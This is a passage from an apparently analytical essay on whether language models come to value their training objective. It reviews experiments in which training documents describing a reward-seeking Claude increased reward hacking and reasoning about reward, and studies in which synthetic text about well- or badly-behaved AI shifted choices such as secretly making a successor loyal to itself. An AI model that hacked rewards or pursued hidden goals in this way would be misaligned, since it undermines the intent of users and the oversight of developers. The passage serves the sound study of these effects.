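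GPT-3 failed when it was trained on a single description of each chatbot. When the researchers paraphrased each description in 300 ways, it often answered as the description required, and rephrasing only a tenth of the training examples was enough to raise its score above the untrained model's 2%. Larger models did better in both the GPT-3 family and Meta's LLaMA-1 family. Models partly succeeded when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so that they had to combine two separate facts. A description in training text can therefore change how a model behaves, at least if it appears in many wordings.

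*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) bears more directly on whether a model values a training objective. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of a request. The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate documents about two fictional worlds. In one, Claude aims above all to maximise its reward function and always hacks when it can. In the other, Claude puts the user's intent above everything and never hacks. None of the documents contained an example of hacking.

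They trained several models on about 150 million tokens of the first kind or 92 million of the second, with three passes through each set. Then they gave the models tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. The models could reason in a scratchpad and were told that no overseer would see it. Other models judged the answers and the reasoning.

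| | Before the documents | After documents in which Claude seeks reward | After documents in which Claude follows the user's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reasoning about getting reward, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about getting reward, Haiku model | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

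Larger models learned more of the reasoning about reward. In the largest model, this reasoning increased even after training on the documents about a well-behaved Claude, some of which said that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. Apparently, even a reassuring description of an objective can teach a model to think in terms of that objective.

The effects shrank after realistic further training. Reasoning about reward fell below 1% under several methods, and the models stopped trying to cheat on programming tests by overwriting them. In another test, Hu and colleagues first trained models to be helpful, which left little reasoning about reward, and then put them in an environment that rewarded both cheating and honest solutions. Models trained on documents about a reward-seeking Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others. So the documents still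 affected how the models responded to later training after their visible effect had faded.

Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary. They used a large volume of artificial text, all of it at the end of the prediction stage, and the models lost some ability. Descriptions of the objective scattered through trillions of tokens may have much less effect.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers. Models that learned to hack their rewards also misbehaved more widely, and ordinary safety training removed this on chat-like prompts but not on tasks where the model acts on its own. Documents that cut the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour eliminated the wider misbehaviour. The way text describes an act therefore seems to influence what else a model will do after learning to do it.

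### Growing up on text about good and bad AI

These studies all altered models that had already completed most or all of the prediction stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained networks with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, and changed only the text about AI. They filtered most such text out of one network's data. They added synthetic documents to the data for others, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes decisions behaved either well or badly.

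They then posed 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI system designing its successor has to choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. Some questions came from articles and had matching synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks and had none. The figures give the share of misaligned choices before any later training:

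| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it extended to questions they did not cover. The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not extend to such questions. A network that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% may not indicate much of a disposition either way, but the drop to 9% is harder to explain as guessing.

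The effect also survived further training. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the network that had read about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Before further training, adding the documents only near the end of the prediction stage changed the networks' choices more than spreading them throughout. This is relevant to the argument about late arrival, because a network that has already learned most of what it will learn can still pick up a new pattern of behaviour from text.

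Tice and colleagues point out that their models are small, that two-option questions are a simple test, and that they lacked the resources to repeat runs with different random starts. They also found that the documents did not protect a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly bad behaviour.

### Whose goals the text describes

None of these experiments measured whether a network values low prediction loss. Tice and colleagues say that their questions measure how the network predicts an "AI assistant" will behave. Berglund and colleagues asked for a named chatbot's answers, and Hu and colleagues described Claude and then gave tasks to a model that was playing Claude. In each case the text changed which character the network wrote, and a network could do that without a separate goal, just as it can write dialogue for a pirate.

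The reward-hacking study comes closest, because its models learned to reason about a training objective from descriptions alone. But that objective was reward for completing tasks, and the models could act to get more of it. A predictor in ordinary training can't act to lower its loss, so it has no behaviour that corresponds to hacking. Documents claiming that language models want low cross-entropy might lead a network to write "I want to predict well" whenever it writes as an AI, but they would leave its predictions for ordinary text unchanged.

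Existing text probably contains few descriptions of AI systems that want to predict accurately. A small technical literature imagines such systems, but most writing about AI systems with goals describes them as wanting power, survival or to serve people. If a network's character came to match the more common descriptions, it would be unlikely to want low loss.

A more direct test would add documents about models that value low loss to the training data, then let the network choose which passage to read next. Researchers could check whether it gave up something else, such as completing an assigned task, to get the more predictable passage. Even that result would be hard to interpret, since the network might choose the predictable passage only because the documents led it to expect that a language model would.

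### The outcome that a described objective favours

Humans evolved without a concept of inclusive fitness, which was one obstacle to their valuing it. Text about the objective removes this obstacle for a model, so a model is somewhat more likely to value low loss for its own sake than the human case suggests. It also weakens the evidence from predictive learning in the brain. People don't value accurate sensory prediction for its own sake, but until recently they had no concept of it either. The missing concept explains this only partly, because people can enjoy a quiet, familiar room without any theory of prediction, much as they enjoy sugar without a theory of nutrition.

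On the invented scale, having the objective described in the training text might raise the estimate for low loss as an end from about 15% to 17% or 18%. A larger increase would need some reason for training to turn the concept into a goal, and ordinary prediction provides none. The probability of low loss as a means should also rise, and by proportionally more if the network has goals that extend beyond the present prediction, because that outcome requires the network to know about its training. Most of the probability added to these two outcomes is taken from stand-in goals, the only kind available to creatures that did not know what was selecting them. A network with no separate goal remains the most likely result, since it can learn everything the text says about its objective and use it only to predict more text.
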